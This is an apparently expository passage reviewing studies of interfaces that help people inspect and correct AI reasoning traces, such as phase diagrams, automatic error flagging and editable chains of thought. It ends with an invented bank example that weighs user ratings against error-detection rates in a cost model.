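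Zhou and colleagues' solutions had only a few steps, while a reasoning model's trace can have hundreds. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for these longer traces. A separate language model sorts the trace into phases, such as defining the problem, trying a first solution and checking it, and writes a sentence about each. The reader sees the phases as blocks or on a timeline and can click through to the original text.

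Eighteen people each tried the raw text and both diagrams. They gave the diagrams a median of 8 out of 10 for usefulness, compared with 4 for the raw text, and 17 of the 18 preferred a diagram. Compared with the raw text, they also rated the timeline significantly easier and the blocks significantly less work.

The diagrams did not help people judge whether the model's answer was right. Of 18 people, 17 judged it correctly with raw text, and 17 and 16 did with the diagrams. The questions were so easy that there was almost no room for improvement, so the result doesn't show that diagrams can't help with this. But a usefulness rating can double without any change in how well people judge answers.

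Felder and colleagues also report how accurately people estimated how much of the trace was checking. The typical error was 0.3 percentage points with the diagrams and 14.6 with raw text. The diagrams displayed the percentage, which makes this difference less impressive.

### Flagging doubtful steps

Software can point readers to steps that may be wrong, rather than leaving them to find mistakes in a diagram themselves. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called ReasonDiag, which searches the web for evidence about factual claims and translates logical steps into formulas so that another program can test whether each conclusion follows. A diagram then marks the doubtful steps in red and shows which later steps depend on them.

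The researchers tested the flags on 13 traces in which annotators had labelled each sentence that could be checked. On average, the tool caught 80.1% of the faulty sentences (its *recall*), but only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged were faulty (its *precision*). At these rates, in a trace with ten faulty sentences, the tool would flag eight of them and about eighteen sentences that were fine. Just asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong gave fewer false flags but caught only 65.8% of the errors.

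Chen and her co-workers preferred too many flags to too few, since a reader can dismiss a false flag but may never find an unflagged error. This makes sense as long as people keep checking the flags. A loan officer who has dismissed eighteen flags that morning may dismiss the nineteenth without reading it. Many of the false flags arose because the tool wrongly flagged a step near the start and then flagged the steps that relied on it.

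Sixteen people used the tool on two flawed traces. On seven-point scales, their ratings averaged 6.25 for locating faulty steps and 5.94 for ease of use. These ratings are high, but nobody did the same task without the tool, and the paper doesn't report how many errors people found. One participant rated the tool lower for explaining the cause of an error and said working out the cause still took a fair amount of reasoning.

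Hospitals most need to know what people do with the steps that the tool doesn't flag. If doctors stop reading those steps, they will miss the fifth of errors that the tool misses, including some they would have caught without it. A study could test this by planting some errors that the tool flags and others that it doesn't, and comparing how often people find the unflagged ones with and without the tool.

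### Editing the reasoning

A doctor who sees that step 3 is false will naturally want to correct it. In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), Pang and colleagues built a prototype that allows this by turning a model's chain of thought into a hierarchy of topics that users can inspect and change while the model is working. They report that the 16 participants in their study could quickly spot and interrupt mistaken reasoning and steer the model towards an answer that suited them. This is encouraging, but such a small study provides little evidence about how many errors people miss.

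Editing a model's reasoning corrects its advice only if the model's answer depends on the text the user changed, and it may not. A doctor can also make good advice bad by "correcting" a true step, so a trial of editable reasoning has to include sound arguments and count how many become unsound after users edit them.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how 248 people worked with AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for everyday jobs such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, and people could take part in both planning and carrying out the work. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people were involved as needed in carrying it out. But people also easily misplaced their trust in plans that merely looked plausible, and being allowed to change a plan doesn't help someone who sees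 nothing wrong with it.

### Responding to the user's own argument

All these designs start from the AI's reasoning. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested one that starts from the person's reasoning. The 21 participants chose investment funds for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old. One assistant gave them recommendations. With the other, they first wrote down what they planned to buy or sell and why, and a language model then inserted comments into their text.

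People made slightly better decisions when the model commented on their own reasons than when it gave recommendations, and the comments fitted their thinking better. The recommendations took less effort and gave them more new ideas. People were evenly split on which they preferred, and their preferences varied with their personality, expertise and way of making decisions. Writing out reasons takes time. In a pilot, ten people took about eight minutes to choose a portfolio and explain it, which would be far too long for most decisions on a hospital ward.

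Reicherts and colleagues did not plant errors in the comments, and an investment choice has no single right answer, so their study can't show whether people would catch bad feedback. In the kidney case, the doctor might write that the patient needs fluid because the kidneys are short of blood. A good comment would mention the heart failure. If the model's reasoning included step 3, its comment would support the doctor's explanation, and the mistake might then be harder to notice than if only the model had made it.

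### Choosing between a popular design and a stricter one

The design that people like best sometimes isn't the one that helps them catch the most errors. A bank choosing between two such designs has to consider the ratings and detection rates, and also estimate how often the AI is wrong, what a missed error costs, how long checking takes, and how many people will stop using each design.

In an invented example, a bank has tested two ways of presenting an AI's reasoning to loan officers. One is a short summary. The other is stricter and has officers make their own decision before working through a diagram. Officers who stop using either display still see the AI's recommendation, but they accept it without checking.

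| | Summary | Stricter display |
|---|---|---|
| Average usefulness rating (1–7) | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Wrong recommendations caught by those who use it | 50% | 70% |
| Minutes per recommendation | 1 | 3 |
| Officers still using it after six months | 95% | 75% |

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, L the cost of missing one, u the share of officers who still use the display, h the share of errors they catch, t the minutes they spend and w the cost of a minute. If both displays produce equally costly false alarms, the average cost per recommendation is

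e × L × (1 − u × h) + u × t × w.

The first part is the cost of missed errors and the second is the cost of checking. Suppose that 5% of recommendations are wrong, a missed error costs £2,000 and a minute costs £1. For every thousand recommendations:

| | Errors caught, of 50 | Cost of missed errors | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 23.75 | £52,500 | £950 | £53,450 |
| Stricter display | 26.25 | £47,500 | £2,250 | £49,750 |

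The stricter display is cheaper, but its lead in errors caught is 20 percentage points among people who use it and only 5 across all officers. If only 65% of officers kept using it, the bank would catch 22.75 errors with it, fewer than with the summary, and pay £56,450. The two displays catch the same number of errors when about 68% of officers still use the stricter one. Below that share, the stricter display catches fewer errors than the summary, so raising the assumed cost of a missed error cannot justify it.

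Whether the stricter display is worth its extra time also depends on the error rate, e. With the original figures, a missed error must cost more than £26 divided by e, which is £520 when 5% of recommendations are wrong and £2,600 when 1% are. A more accurate AI could therefore make the summary the better choice, even if neither display changes.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving forcing designs for the decisions they are most likely to improve. Suppose the bank can identify a fifth of its loans that contain half of the wrong recommendations, and it uses the stricter display for those and the summary for the rest. If officers mind the stricter display less because they see it less often, and 90% keep using it, the total falls to £46,050. If still only 75% keep using it, the total is £51,210, which is worse than using the stricter display for every loan.

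The bank is least likely to know what share of officers will keep using the display. Usefulness ratings can help, since Davis designed his scales to predict use, but a rating of 4.5 doesn't directly imply that 75% of officers will keep using it. The bank would do better to run each display for several months, log how officers use it, and find out who stops. If the officers who stop are those who caught the most errors, the rest will catch fewer than 70% of errors, and the stricter display may do worse than the summary.
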